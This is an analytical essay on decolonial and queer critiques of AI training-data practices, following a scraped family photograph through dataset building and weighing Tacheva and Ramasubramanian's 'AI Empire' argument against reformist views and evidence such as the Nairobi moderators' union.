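# Decolonial and queer critiques of AI data practices and data ownership

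## How AI data is made, and what the critics object to

Decolonial and queer critiques of AI data practices overlap, and both examine how companies and researchers gather, sort and own the data they use to build AI systems. Decolonial critics connect these practices to hierarchies that colonial rule created and that outlived it. Queer critics question the categories of gender and sexuality that dataset makers use, and the norms behind those categories. Both groups want the people described by data to have much more say over it. The decolonial strand is fairly young. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, trace the first link between computing and colonialism to a 2010 conference paper on "postcolonial computing".

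Most of the objections concern particular steps in making a dataset. A family photograph that somebody posts on a public web page can illustrate these steps.

### From a posted photograph to a trained model

Developers of image generators have grown wary of disclosing their training data. Jasper Research, a company research group, is an exception. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose about 90 million images from 2.9 billion candidates, added 13.8 million synthetic ones, and trained a text-to-image model on the result.

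The first step is copying, and nobody asks the family about it. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has archived public web pages since 2008. LAION, a German non-profit, searched that archive for image links and the short descriptions that web authors attach to pictures, and published 5.86 billion link-and-description pairs as a dataset called LAION-5B. Jasper's staff then downloaded the English-language part of it along with five other collections. Some of their pictures came from Flickr, where the uploader had chosen a licence that permits reuse. That licence reflects the photographer's choice, but not necessarily the choice of the person in the picture.

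Families may not know that their children's photographs are in an AI dataset. Human Rights Watch researchers examined fewer than 0.0001 percent of the image-caption pairs in LAION-5B and still found 190 photographs of Australian children (*Australia*, 2024). One shows two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural, with a caption that gives their full names and their preschool in Perth. Another came from a YouTube video that its maker had kept out of search results. LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset, promised to remove them, and suggested that families take the originals off the public web. That September, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION had removed some of the children's photographs.

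The next step is filtering, which removes most pictures. From the two largest sources, Jasper's staff discarded images that were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or scored below 5 on an automatic measure of beauty. That left roughly 91 million of 2.8 billion pictures, about 3 percent.

The beauty score comes from LAION too. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed its origins from code, blog posts and an unlisted YouTube video. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the scoring model alone and based its design largely on what looked right to him. Most of the ratings he trained it on came from members of an English-language photography contest site, and the rest from AI enthusiasts. His taste and the raters' therefore helped decide whether a stranger's family picture counted as beautiful.

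Later filters removed unsafe images, duplicates, and 2.42 million pictures from blocklisted web domains, including those of stock-photo firms such as Getty and Shutterstock. Aubin and colleagues note that this does not guarantee legal clearance. The blocklist also favours some owners over others, because it removes the pictures of a photo agency with restrictive terms before release, while a family has to find its picture in the dataset and write in to have it removed.

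Builders of text datasets also filter them, often for toxicity. Google has used Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text looks, to clean training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) points out that this filtering happens before a model exists, so the model never learns from text the tool wrongly scored as toxic.

People or AI models then label what is left. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes initial labelling as requiring large amounts of human labour. Jasper avoided most of this labour by having four AI models write new captions. Only about ten people took part, voting on which captions were better. Another model sorted a sample of 5 million images by who appeared in them. For gender, Jasper's instructions gave the model the options "masculine", "feminine" and "mixed". For cultural origin, they gave it a list on which "indigenous" is a single entry, as is "italian".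 Human Rights Watch had found Anangu, Arrernte, Tiwi and Warlpiri children in LAION-5B, with captions that named the people they belonged to. Jasper's list would give these children the same label as members of every other Indigenous people. Aubin and colleagues added the labels to measure how far the dataset leans towards Europe and North America, and they warn users not to treat them as facts about individuals.

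Finally, Jasper trained its model and put the dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, under a licence that allows commercial use. According to the accompanying datasheet, Jasper's staff did not obtain consent, notify anyone or blur faces. The release contains copies of the images themselves, so a picture stays available there after its owner deletes the original page. People can ask for removal, but Jasper will apply it only to the latest version, and older versions stay online.

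A model that has already learned from a picture is even harder to correct. Human Rights Watch argues that current models cannot forget their training data, and that this may particularly harm First Nations peoples, many of whom restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning. LAION disputes a related claim, that models trained on its data can reproduce personal data verbatim.

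Jasper is unusual only in how openly its staff wrote this down. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, describes the general pattern, in which a small group of decision-makers unilaterally sets the rules for collecting and selecting data.

### The critics' vocabulary

Critics call what happened to the photograph *datafication*, the conversion of human life into digital information, very often for profit. In MONET, a family picture becomes a beauty score, a count of faces, the coordinates of those faces, and several strings of numbers that let a computer find similar pictures.

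*Colonialism* is the control of one group over the territory or behaviour of another, as in British rule of Kenya until 1963. *Coloniality*, a term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, means the hierarchies of power and knowledge that colonial rule created and that outlast it. *Decolonial Data Law and Governance* (de Souza, Mukiri Smith and Taylor, 2024) gives an example from Kenya. In July 2023, sixty years after independence, Kenya's National Assembly received a petition on behalf of workers who had labelled violent, racist and sexist material for OpenAI at about two dollars an hour, without proper preparation or safeguards. De Souza and colleagues argue that the legacy of colonialism left countries too poor to build their own digital infrastructure, so foreign firms supply the connections and the jobs on terms that favour the firms.

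The political theorist Cedric Robinson made famous the thesis of *racial capitalism*, that capitalism and racism grew up together and sustain each other. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, discuss American landlords who buy automated scores of prospective tenants. The scores are based on eviction, arrest and credit records, which are often of poor quality and reflect a housing market with a long racial history. The landlord gains information, the screening firm earns a fee, and people of colour lose homes more often than others. This can happen without anyone involved holding a racist belief, which is roughly why critics want a word for the system.

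*Heteropatriarchy* is a social order that treats male authority and heterosexuality as natural and everything else as deviant. LAION's beauty score is a possible example. Taylor and colleagues found that captions of the roughly 625,000 images scoring 6.5 or more mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and LGBTQ+ people less often. The words "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20, and "nonbinary" in none. Taylor and colleagues connect this to the male gaze of Western art, in which painters depicted women to please a male viewer.

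*Intersectionality*, a term coined by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is the idea that forms of oppression combine, so studying them one at a time misses some of the harm. Schelenz (2025) traces it to Black feminist work on how Black women are oppressed by race, gender and class combined. The best-known example in AI is a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. They sorted the errors by gender and skin tone together and found that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

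### Where the two critiques differ and where they meet

Decolonial and queer critics would ask different questions about the same photograph. A decolonial critic starts from land, labour and knowledge, and would ask who took the picture from whom, who labelled it and for what pay, and whose idea of a good image set the threshold. *Queer critique* starts from categories and the norms behind them. A queer critic looking at Jasper's gender field would ask why a stranger's photograph needs a gender at all, and what happens to someone whom neither "masculine" nor "feminine" describes. Hiring more labellers or paying them better would not answer that question.

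The remedies can also conflict. For a people to govern data about itself, someone has to decide who belongs to it, and queer critics are suspicious of that kind of boundary.

Yet the decolonial and queer critiques share a root in Quijano's account of coloniality. De Souza and colleagues list four things that colonial powers sought to control: the economy, political authority, knowledge, and gender and sexuality. On this view, colonisers also imposed the strict division into men and women, with heterosexuality as the rule. Tacheva, Appedu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Abolition as Decolonial Rupture in AI Empire*, combine the two critiques in a single demand for a "right to be unreadable", meaning a right to reject colonial systems of classification and their binaries. In practice the critiques often stay separate. De Souza and colleagues say their own collection of papers deals with economy,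 institutions and knowledge, which leaves out gender and sexuality.

### Three claims that need separating

Much writing in this field does not separate three claims. The first is that AI data practices harm people. The second is that the harm is colonial, meaning it continues colonial rule, or heteronormative, meaning it enforces heterosexuality and fixed gender as the norm. The third and most radical is that reform cannot fix it.

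Many writers accept only part of the decolonial critique. According to Couldry and Mejias, who argue that data extraction is a new phase of colonialism, Segura and Waisbord object that exploitation through data is real but lacks the brutal physical violence of colonial conquest, and so prefer the term "data extractivism". Others accept the colonial diagnosis but still want reform. In 2020, Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind, with Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, used decolonial theory to argue for improving the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI. Klein and D'Ignazio describe AI research in terms of racial capitalism and colonial dynamics, then offer principles for improving it, including evaluating models before release.

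In *AI Empire*, Tacheva and Ramasubramanian (2023) make all three claims. They see AI as a networked global order rooted in interlocking systems of oppression, and conclude that any attempt to reform it from within those systems is "doomed to failure" and may make things worse.

The choice of remedy depends on the second claim, which can look like a dispute over words. If the problem with the photograph is a breach of privacy, a consent form and a working delete button would do much to fix it. But if the problem is that outsiders have again assumed a right to take what they find, the family's community needs authority over the data, which a better consent form would not provide.

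A different problem with the third claim is that it's hard to say what would count against it. Tacheva and colleagues insist that abolishing AI Empire does not mean rejecting technology, and they praise Indigenous computing projects and Brazilian platform co-operatives. If a community takes over a dataset and runs it well, a reformer will call that a successful reform, but an abolitionist may call it a break with the system. Unless critics say beforehand how to tell the two apart, no such success could refute their claim.

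### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory bears mainly on the second claim. Whether data extraction is colonial depends partly on what one considers central to colonialism, such as violence or appropriation, and counting images cannot settle that. Theory cannot establish how many people are harmed or how badly.

Audits, which examine a dataset or a filter directly, are better at finding disparities than at explaining them. Taylor and colleagues ran LAION's beauty score over 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. No African, Oceanian, Native American or Islamic work reached 6.5, and they read this as an "imperial gaze". But none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached it either, nor did any medieval art. The median score was 5.73 for European paintings, 4.71 for the department of African, Oceanian and ancient American art, and 4.29 for Greek and Roman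 art. Jasper's cut-off of 5 would remove more than half of the images in each of the last two groups. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a good part of this disparity arises because the score rates flat, realistic pictures above photographs of objects. Because an audit alone cannot establish where a bias came from, they also studied how Schuhmann made the score.

Tests of finished models come closer to what users encounter. A researcher can change one word in a prompt, such as a person's gender or nationality, and compare the results. This can reveal unequal treatment, but usually not which step of the pipeline produced it.

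Researchers have to ask people how this treatment affects them. Through interviews and surveys, they can document harms that no dataset contains, such as distress from labelling abusive material, and learn what people would want done instead. A few dozen volunteers are enough to establish that an experience exists, but not how common it is.

Case studies matter most for the third claim. One community-run dataset that lasts and leaves people better off is evidence that data practices can change without capitalism ending first. A failed one is weaker evidence, since it may have failed because it lacked money.

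Law is evidence of what a state will recognise and enforce, but it often lags behind the harm. Between January and March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator received over 100 reports of anonymous accounts misusing images from school websites and social media, many of them to make AI fakes of pupils and staff. Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) reports that the country's children's privacy code was still a draft that July, and that campaigners were asking the government to add an explicit ban on scraping children's photographs for AI training.

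## Tacheva and Ramasubramanian on AI Empire and data resurgence

Jasmina Tacheva and Srividya Ramasubramanian think that measures such as a ban on scraping children's photographs cannot solve the problem with how companies make AI. Campaigners for such a ban in Australia assume that a good law can change how these companies work. Tacheva works in information studies and Ramasubramanian in communication, both at Syracuse University. Their article on AI Empire appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in December 2023.

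Tacheva and Ramasubramanian argue that old systems of oppression, which they call the roots of AI, give rise to five mechanisms of control, and that these mechanisms lead to visible practices such as the mass collection of face and fingerprint data. They call most reforms cosmetic because those reforms address the practices and leave the roots in place.

### Why they call it an empire

The term "Empire" comes from the political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, whose book *Empire* appeared around the turn of the century. They used it to mean a global system of domination with no capital city, rather than a state with colonies. Power in this system lies with a network of decision-makers and often exceeds that of any nation-state. In their view, the system depended more and more on "immaterial" labour, meaning work with knowledge, language and emotion, and computers were making other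 kinds of work more like it.

Tacheva and Ramasubramanian concede that the word "empire" may seem pretentious, but they keep it because it lets them treat very different actors as parts of one order. These actors include American technology firms as well as Spotify, Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of their best evidence for a network is mundane outsourcing work. Sama and Majorel, two outsourcing firms with staff in Kenya, supplied workers who helped to train ChatGPT, and Meta and TikTok hired the same two firms. Companies on opposite sides of a supposed race between the United States and China therefore drew on the same pool of labour.

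Tacheva and Ramasubramanian define AI just as broadly, to include the whole life cycle of algorithms and the data, labour, logistics, politics, culture and ideology behind them. This definition is useful for description, since somebody who studied only the code would miss the office in Nairobi. But it makes their argument that AI cannot be reformed unclear, because "AI" could mean a chatbot or much of the world economy.

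### The roots

Tacheva and Ramasubramanian start with heteropatriarchy, because the feminist scholars they follow trace colonialism and capitalism back to it. One such account describes women's bodies as the "first colony". Their AI example is WhatsApp, which advertised that its software had found and banned over two million accounts in India for mass or automated messaging. They object that closing accounts is not a commitment to fight hateful content, and that Black and Brown trans women still suffer the worst of the abuse from organised trolls. The criticism is fair, but it is evidence of neglect, which is weaker than evidence that the software enforces a sexual norm.

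The artist Hito Steyerl's experience illustrates racial capitalism and white supremacy. She discovered that developers had used her name and face, which were available online, to improve software that classifies people by race, as part of the effort to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China. She concluded that most faces that have appeared online have probably been used in similar operations. That is a guess, but her case shows how a picture taken in one country can help a government control people in another.

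The last root is *modernity/coloniality*. Decolonial theorists such as Quijano and Walter Mignolo hold that Europe's story of its own progress cannot be separated from its colonial rule, because the story justified the rule. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian apply this idea to language. Google's chief executive had said that the company's chatbot, then called Bard, picked up Bengali without explicit instruction. They reply that nobody set out to serve Bengali speakers, so any linguistic diversity was accidental, and English remains the language of AI Empire. Following the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, they regard the imposition of English as a way of perpetuating colonial habits of thought. They add that ChatGPT and similar systems seem to do this even more effectively than colonial mandates did. They offer no measurement to support this comparison, and a chatbot that answers in Bengali is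 an odd example to use for it.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò rejects the pairing of modernity with coloniality altogether. In a Times Higher Education profile, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, he says that Christianity brought modernity to West Africa, largely through Africans who had returned from abroad, and that colonialism then "subverted" it. If he is right, colonial rule wronged Africans partly by keeping modern things from them, and an African who wants more and better AI may be asking for something colonialism withheld. According to African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?*, he also complains that decolonial critics do not separate what belonged to the colonial project from what merely happened alongside it, and that they presume Africans who value foreign ideas must have colonised minds.

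Táíwò criticizes decolonial thought in general, but his complaints apply fairly directly to the argument about English. African intellectuals disagree about whether a language is still colonial after generations of people have made it their own, and Tacheva and Ramasubramanian give only Ngũgĩ's side.

### The five mechanisms

*Extractivism* is the logic of treating people, places and knowledge as resources to take for profit. One of Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's examples is what the scholar Erin McElroy calls "siliconization", in which Western technology companies absorb a city's local technical culture and infrastructure, and the resulting gentrification displaces residents. They call even charitable technology projects in poorer countries "inevitably extractivist", because such projects redefine the social good as something companies can count and profit from.

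*Automation* means using software to make decisions such as who qualifies for housing or welfare. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian object to these decisions and to advertising the work as automatic when much of it depends on hidden human annotators.

*Essentialism* reduces varied people to a fixed set of measurable traits. It is the mechanism closest to the queer critique, but Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's treatment of it is disappointingly thin. They write mostly about Silicon Valley's image of itself, in which founders pose as outsiders fighting an establishment while relying on family money and investors. One of their cases is Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. They name no dataset or model that sorts people by such traits. They give a much better example under another heading, where they discuss facial recognition systems in public places in the European Union that classify bystanders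 into ethnic categories such as Roma and Sinti.

That example belongs to *surveillance*, the constant monitoring that lets institutions decide each person's place. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian also describe how, in 2018, the organisers of an HIV study commissioned by the Kenyan government tried to collect participants' fingerprints. Opposition was nearly unanimous. People feared the authorities could use the prints to prosecute participants, especially sex workers, queer and trans people, and people who inject drugs.

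*Containment* is the practice of marking some people as surplus and keeping them in their place. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's example is Nextdoor, a neighbourhood app they regard as a tool of informal policing, with users deciding who belongs on their street. They also mention governments that restrict internet access to contain protest, as in Kashmir, though this doesn't require AI.

The examples are real, and seeing them together makes it easier to notice that very different systems keep harming the same people. The explanation for this pattern is less convincing. Perhaps the most extreme case in the article is Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities combine face scans, voiceprints and compulsory DNA samples into profiles linked to national identity numbers. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian fit China into their framework by pointing to its reliance on capitalist market growth. That may help to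 explain why Chinese firms sell cameras, but not why the state used them to watch Uyghurs. A historian would probably start with the history of China's rule over Xinjiang, which the article barely mentions.

### Data resurgence

The Kenyans who refused to give their fingerprints were protecting themselves, but they also had a view about how a health study should treat people. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian call responses like this *data resurgence*, in which communities harmed by AI resist it, refuse it and invent alternatives. They introduced the term in a March 2023 preprint, but this account relies on their other papers and on writers who use the term.

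One of those writers is Preston Taylor Stone, a queer studies scholar at Brandeis University and guest editor of Feral Feminisms' *Feral Intelligence (FI)* (2026), a call for papers on queer approaches to generative AI. Stone observes that others have long cast Indigenous, Black, queer, trans and disabled people as vulnerable. Stone accepts that AI harms them, but also emphasizes their ingenuity, their long practice of refusal, and the ideas they already have about what justice could look like. Stone lists relationality, sovereignty and liberatory practice. Roughly, these mean that knowledge carries obligations to other people, that a community should govern itself, and that theory should help people get free.

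Data resurgence changes who counts as an expert. A dataset builder who sees First Nations communities as vulnerable would treat their mourning restrictions on photographs as a sensitivity to manage, perhaps with a removal form. Someone who takes data resurgence seriously would learn from them how images should circulate, and would ask the community before copying anything.

Stone's version is combative. The call is for studies of AI's breakdowns, hallucinations and leaks, not for queer or feminist work that would "humanize" the technology. Contributions are not due to be published until autumn 2027, so the call is evidence that scholars find the idea of data resurgence useful, but not yet that anyone has applied it successfully.

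*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a related proposal, sorts challenges to the supposed inevitability of AI under the four verbs in its title. Data resurgence does not distinguish between them, which is a weakness for policy. A community that refuses to appear in any dataset needs a right to be left out, while one that wants to build its own speech recogniser needs recordings, computers and money, and may need some members to volunteer the same data that others would withhold.

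### AI abolition and its precedents

Tacheva's later papers with other colleagues turn the argument into a demand for abolition. In *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) examined more than 1,200 items, including company statements, scholarly papers, policy briefs and news stories. They found that both supporters and critics describe AI as unstoppable, and they argue that such talk limits what people can imagine and build. They trace the underlying story of progress to the first contact between Europeans and the peoples of the Americas. A collection of texts can establish that this kind of talk is common, but not that it stopped anyone from building anything.

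The 2024 paper dismisses what it calls the "bad apples" approach to reforming the industry and asks instead whether the systems of surveillance, exploitation and segregation that sustain AI should exist at all. It also objects to people calling the progress of AI inevitable, yet a year earlier Tacheva, one of its authors, had written with Ramasubramanian that attempts to reform AI from within were doomed. Both are predictions that human choices will make no difference, though Tacheva could answer that she expects only reformers inside the system to fail and has plenty of hope for movements outside it.

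In their 2025 paper, Tacheva and colleagues turn from the most visible harms, such as predictive policing, to hiring software, lending, health risk scores and content moderation, which they believe shape people into subjects who are easier to govern. They say that better regulation, more transparency and correcting bias all "tinker at the edges", and they argue instead for the right to be unreadable.

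A loan application shows how the proposals differ. A transparency rule would require the bank to tell the applicant why its software rejected her. Correcting bias might bring the error rate for people like her closer to everyone else's. The right to be unreadable would let her reject the categories the software uses, including any that force her identity into one of two options.

Tacheva and Ramasubramanian do not explain whether someone who opts out of a bank's data collection would still get a loan. This matters, since their 2023 article counts it as a harm when a system fails to recognise people of certain races or genders because they are missing from the data. Being unreadable is attractive only to someone who chooses it and isn't penalised for it. Guaranteeing that would probably require a law that forbids banks from penalising people who opt out and a regulator to enforce it, both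 of which are reforms.

The paper's other contribution is historical. It builds on Chela Sandoval, a feminist theorist who argued in the 1990s that cyberspace could be a site of resistance as well as domination. Tacheva and colleagues collect cases in which, as they see it, people turned technology to better ends:

- The writers Toni Cade Bambara and Gloria Anzaldúa experimented with early teleconferencing to connect feminists across borders.
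- Chile's socialist government tried in the early 1970s to coordinate the economy by computer, in a project called Cybersyn.
- Women led the engineering of SVET, an automated greenhouse for growing plants in space, in socialist Bulgaria in the 1980s.
- Indigenous computing projects have developed data practices around sovereignty instead of extraction.
- Workers and communities in Brazil are building digital platforms that they govern democratically.

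These cases are good evidence that technology gets built for reasons other than profit. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the three older ones predate the disputed practice of training models on material copied from millions of strangers. Tacheva and colleagues also describe the whole lineage as coming "from below", which is strange because governments ran both Cybersyn and SVET. In the decade of SVET, the Bulgarian government was forcing its Turkish citizens to take Slavic names. Few people would condemn the SVET greenhouse for that, which suggests that a technology can come out of an oppressive order without being bound to serve it.

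### Does an oppressive origin rule out reform?

In their 2023 article, Tacheva and Ramasubramanian praise people who "hacked, repurposed, and subverted" technologies that others had designed to control them. This praise undermines an argument that a quick reader might find in the article, that nobody can reform AI because oppressive systems created it. That argument would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a thing only by its origin.

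A more charitable reading avoids the fallacy. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian write that generative AI "cannot dissociate itself" from the five mechanisms, which is a claim about the present. On this reading, history matters because it explains why the industry still depends on data taken without consent and on very poorly paid workers. Their examples show that companies depend on these things, but the conclusion requires that companies cannot operate without them. Paying annotators properly would make a model more expensive. The article gives no cost figures, so it cannot show whether the added expense would make the model impossible to build.

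They also argue that companies with enough access to regulators can control reform by weakening a law before it passes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lobbied European regulators to lighten the rules on generative AI so that the law would not class it as "high risk". I find this the most persuasive part of their case, but it is an argument against weak laws rather than against regulation in general. OpenAI would have had little reason to lobby if every possible version of the law were cosmetic.

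The record of reform partly supports them. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) describes attempts to make algorithms fairer and more ethical as important but "largely unsuccessful". However, injustice might be worse without those attempts, and the judgement covers only reforms that centre on the algorithm. Minimum wages, unions and rights over data could work where a fairness metric did not.

Tacheva and Ramasubramanian also define AI broadly. If "AI" includes the politics, labour and ideology of a global order, it is nearly true by definition that no single reform can fix it. The claim would be much more interesting if it were about a particular model or dataset, but they have not shown that it holds there. They move between these two meanings. In the abstract, they ask people to transform the technology and develop it "from the bottom up", but in the conclusion they declare that generative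 AI "cannot be changed".

Reformers draw on much of the same history. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac use it to identify "sites of coloniality" where designers and governments could act differently, such as hidden data work and the testing of unfinished systems on poorer populations.

Abolitionists can also avoid the dilemma by supporting certain reforms. In 1967 the social philosopher André Gorz distinguished two kinds of reform, and *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) applies his distinction to data science. A *reformist reform* aims only at what is practical within the existing system. A *non-reformist reform* starts from what people need and works back to a step they can take now. According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), an interview study about a predictive policing tool, abolitionists often support reforms of the second kind, such as releasing prisoners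 and moving money into communities. The abolitionists opposed the tool itself, while advocates of reform favoured it. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) even counts prison abolition among the strategies for breaking a radical agenda into piecemeal reforms.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) offers something close to an example for AI. It studies real cases in which people abandoned a harmful algorithm or campaigned for its owners to do so. It recommends that owners publish important information early and design systems that are easier to contest and give up, and it suggests that regulators could require this. Such a rule would be an ordinary regulation that makes abolition easier.

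Some abolitionists are also building AI. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes a system designed with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who respond to harm without relying on punishment. Its guiding idea is "tequiology", the linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar's word for technology that follows a community's own way of reaching consensus. One design project cannot prove that the industry is reformable, but it suggests that the 2023 article draws the line between abolishing AI and improving it in the wrong place.

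### The union in Nairobi

Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's main example of resistance is a meeting in Nairobi on 1 May 2023, where content moderators voted to form a union. They write that 184 moderators voted, but their source, TIME, reported more than 150. The figure of 184 probably comes from a lawsuit against Meta. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reports that 184 sacked Facebook moderators were suing the company and that 200 people attended the meeting.

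The interpretation matters more than the slip. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian describe the workers as refusing to take part in making technology "on these terms". These workers wanted better terms. One of their lawyers, Mercy Mutemi, told TIME that they would register the union and "bargain for fair conditions".

Richard Mathenge, who led a team at Sama and co-founded the union, is more specific in *Data Workers Organizing*. He blames the industry for using up workers in the Global South while the profits go north, which is close to the decolonial diagnosis. But his demands include living wages, performance-based incentives, training, industry-wide labour standards and compliance with government regulation. His aim is "fair A.I. development", which Tacheva and Ramasubramanian consider impossible.

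They could reply that what matters is who does the reforming. A company that writes its own ethics code keeps all its power, while a union takes some of it away. By Gorz's standard, the union might well be a non-reformist reform, whatever its members call it. This is a good reply, but it narrows the original thesis. "From within" now means something like "under the control of the powerful" rather than inside capitalism, where every union operates. Many reformers would readily agree that reforms controlled by the powerful tend to disappoint.

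The union also had institutional support from outside. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian contrast collective organising with short-term intervention by an outside force, and name Superrr Lab as one of the workers' partners. TIME reported that Superrr Lab, a German non-profit, paid for the event together with Foxglove, a legal campaign group with funding from the Ford and Open Society foundations. Large Western institutions therefore helped to pay for the article's best example of resistance, though the cause was still the workers' own.

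Events since then give some support to each side. Koebler reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) that Kenyan data workers were still underpaid and still organising in March 2026. A month later, Capital FM reported further job losses in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). An abolitionist can point out that better conditions at an outsourcing firm do little for workers if the client can leave, and a reformer can answer that the law should then hold the client to those conditions.

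### What could count against the framework

Parts of the framework are easy to test and could turn out to be false. Researchers can check whether a given company takes data without consent, or whether a platform favours content that reflects a colonial point of view. The audit in *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examines the second question.

What happens to the Nairobi moderators could test the claim that reform is doomed. If they won a binding contract with decent pay and psychological care, and still had it five years later without the work moving to a cheaper country, that should count against the claim. Evidence that the work moved every time workers organised should support it.

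Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's treatment of charity suggests how they might avoid such a test. They call it extractivism both when a company takes from poor communities and when it gives to them. They may be right about many charitable projects, but because they use the word "inevitably", no project, however generous, could be a counterexample.

Anuradha Ganapathy, a doctoral researcher writing for the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, worries about this habit across critical scholarship. Ganapathy repeats a story from the digital anthropologist Payal Arora about a researcher who looked for oppression on social media and despaired at finding joy. A determined critic can always say that people who enjoy a technology do not understand how power works. Ganapathy also criticizes the industry, describing digital harms as the result of deliberate efforts to consolidate power.

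Tacheva and Ramasubramanian write that the depth of AI's problems is a revelation only to the privileged, especially in the West, and that everyone else struggles with these problems daily. Arora (2025), whose earlier work they cite, argues nearly the reverse in *The privilege of pessimism*. She writes that despair about digital technology is a Western luxury and that young people in the Global South are mostly hopeful about it. She told the Rockefeller Foundation that "survey after survey" finds highly optimistic views of AI there.

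People who are hopeful about technology may still be treated badly. A teenager in Dhaka can love what her phone does for her without knowing who labelled the data behind it, and Arora herself acknowledges the risks of surveillance and control. Young people in general are also a different group from Uyghurs or trans women facing organised abuse. Still, Tacheva and Ramasubramanian claim to argue from the perspective of those most at risk, so they should be willing to change their minds in response to what such people say in surveys.

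Tacheva and Ramasubramanian can answer criticism in general by saying that they never claimed their framework was finished. They acknowledge its "inherent flaws", offer it as a starting point and ask others to keep re-evaluating the mechanisms. This is to their credit, but it is hard to reconcile with their certainty that even the most thoughtful intervention cannot come close to the roots of the problem. The revisions they anticipate are mostly additions to cover new or overlooked forms of oppression.

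Tacheva and Ramasubramanian mention caste as one of several further systems of oppression, and they discuss Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, as a means of controlling Muslims, Dalits and Adivasis. Adding caste to the other roots may not be enough, because the language of decolonisation is itself helping to keep the caste hierarchy in place. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), a study of image generators, warns that groups in India who defend Brahmin dominance already use decolonial arguments to promote their own view of law, and that decolonial approaches to AI could give caste hierarchy a new justification. It proposes combining decolonial thought with anti-caste thought.

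## Does AI data collection repeat colonial extraction?

Groups that defend Brahmin dominance can borrow decolonial language partly because people use the word "colonial" so loosely. Scholars who compare AI data collection with colonial rule usually make more specific claims. They argue that technology companies take a resource without its owners' agreement, or on terms the owners had no part in setting, and that this is excused as progress. They also argue that whole countries come to depend on the companies, and that one way of knowing the world pushes out the others. Some of these parallels are much closer than others.

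### Comparing the features

Colonial powers often took land by declaring that nobody owned it. British authorities treated Australia as *terra nullius*, Latin for nobody's land, and the country's High Court rejected the idea only in 1992. Couldry and Mejias cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argues that companies and governments now treat data the same way, as something "just there" for the taking. This describes web scraping well. LAION indexed Australian families' photographs as if there were nobody to ask, rather than tricking or underpaying the families.

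Where companies do offer terms, users rarely understand them. From 1513, Spanish conquerors in the Americas read the *Requerimiento* aloud to Indigenous people. It told them, in Spanish, which they did not speak, to accept the authority of the Church and the Spanish crown or face war and enslavement. *The Costs of Connection* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) compares it to online terms of service. Both are hard for their audience to understand, but the penalties for refusing differ greatly, since someone who rejects Facebook's terms loses only Facebook. In *Epistemologias de dados, colonialidade do poder e resistência*, the media scholar Paola Ricaurte (2019) considers that loss heavier than it sounds, because people who refuse to produce data are excluded from a society organised around it.

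The terms also depend on where people live. *Decolonial AI* discusses *ethics dumping*, in which organisations export harmful or unethical practices to poorer countries or vulnerable groups. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. Mohamed, Png and Isaac say the company meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. The Nigerian work fits that sequence, but the company had already worked on the 2016 American election when Kenyans voted.

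Colonial rulers usually said that they were doing good. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, an advocate of decolonising AI says that Europeans justified taking resources first by God's will and then by their supposedly superior rationality. The advocate argues that people can now justify similar decisions by pointing to a computer that they assume is correct. OpenAI says that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Nearly every large institution makes a similar claim, sometimes truthfully, so the claim proves little by itself. It is more suspicious when someone uses it as a reason not to ask permission. Couldry and Mejias told Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books in 2024 that the industry does this when it suggests that AI will solve more of our problems if we surrender more data.

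The evidence on dependence is mixed. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, repeat Abeba Birhane's figure that Nigeria imports 90 percent of the software it uses. They also describe Michael Kwet's research on South African schools, where Microsoft and Google supply the software and pupils grow up relying on it. But many rich countries import most of their software too. Dependence looks colonial when a country cannot refuse the terms, and some former colonies can. At the G20 summit in 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows. *Decolonial AI* plausibly presents their refusal as a sign that rich countries were ignoring their interests.

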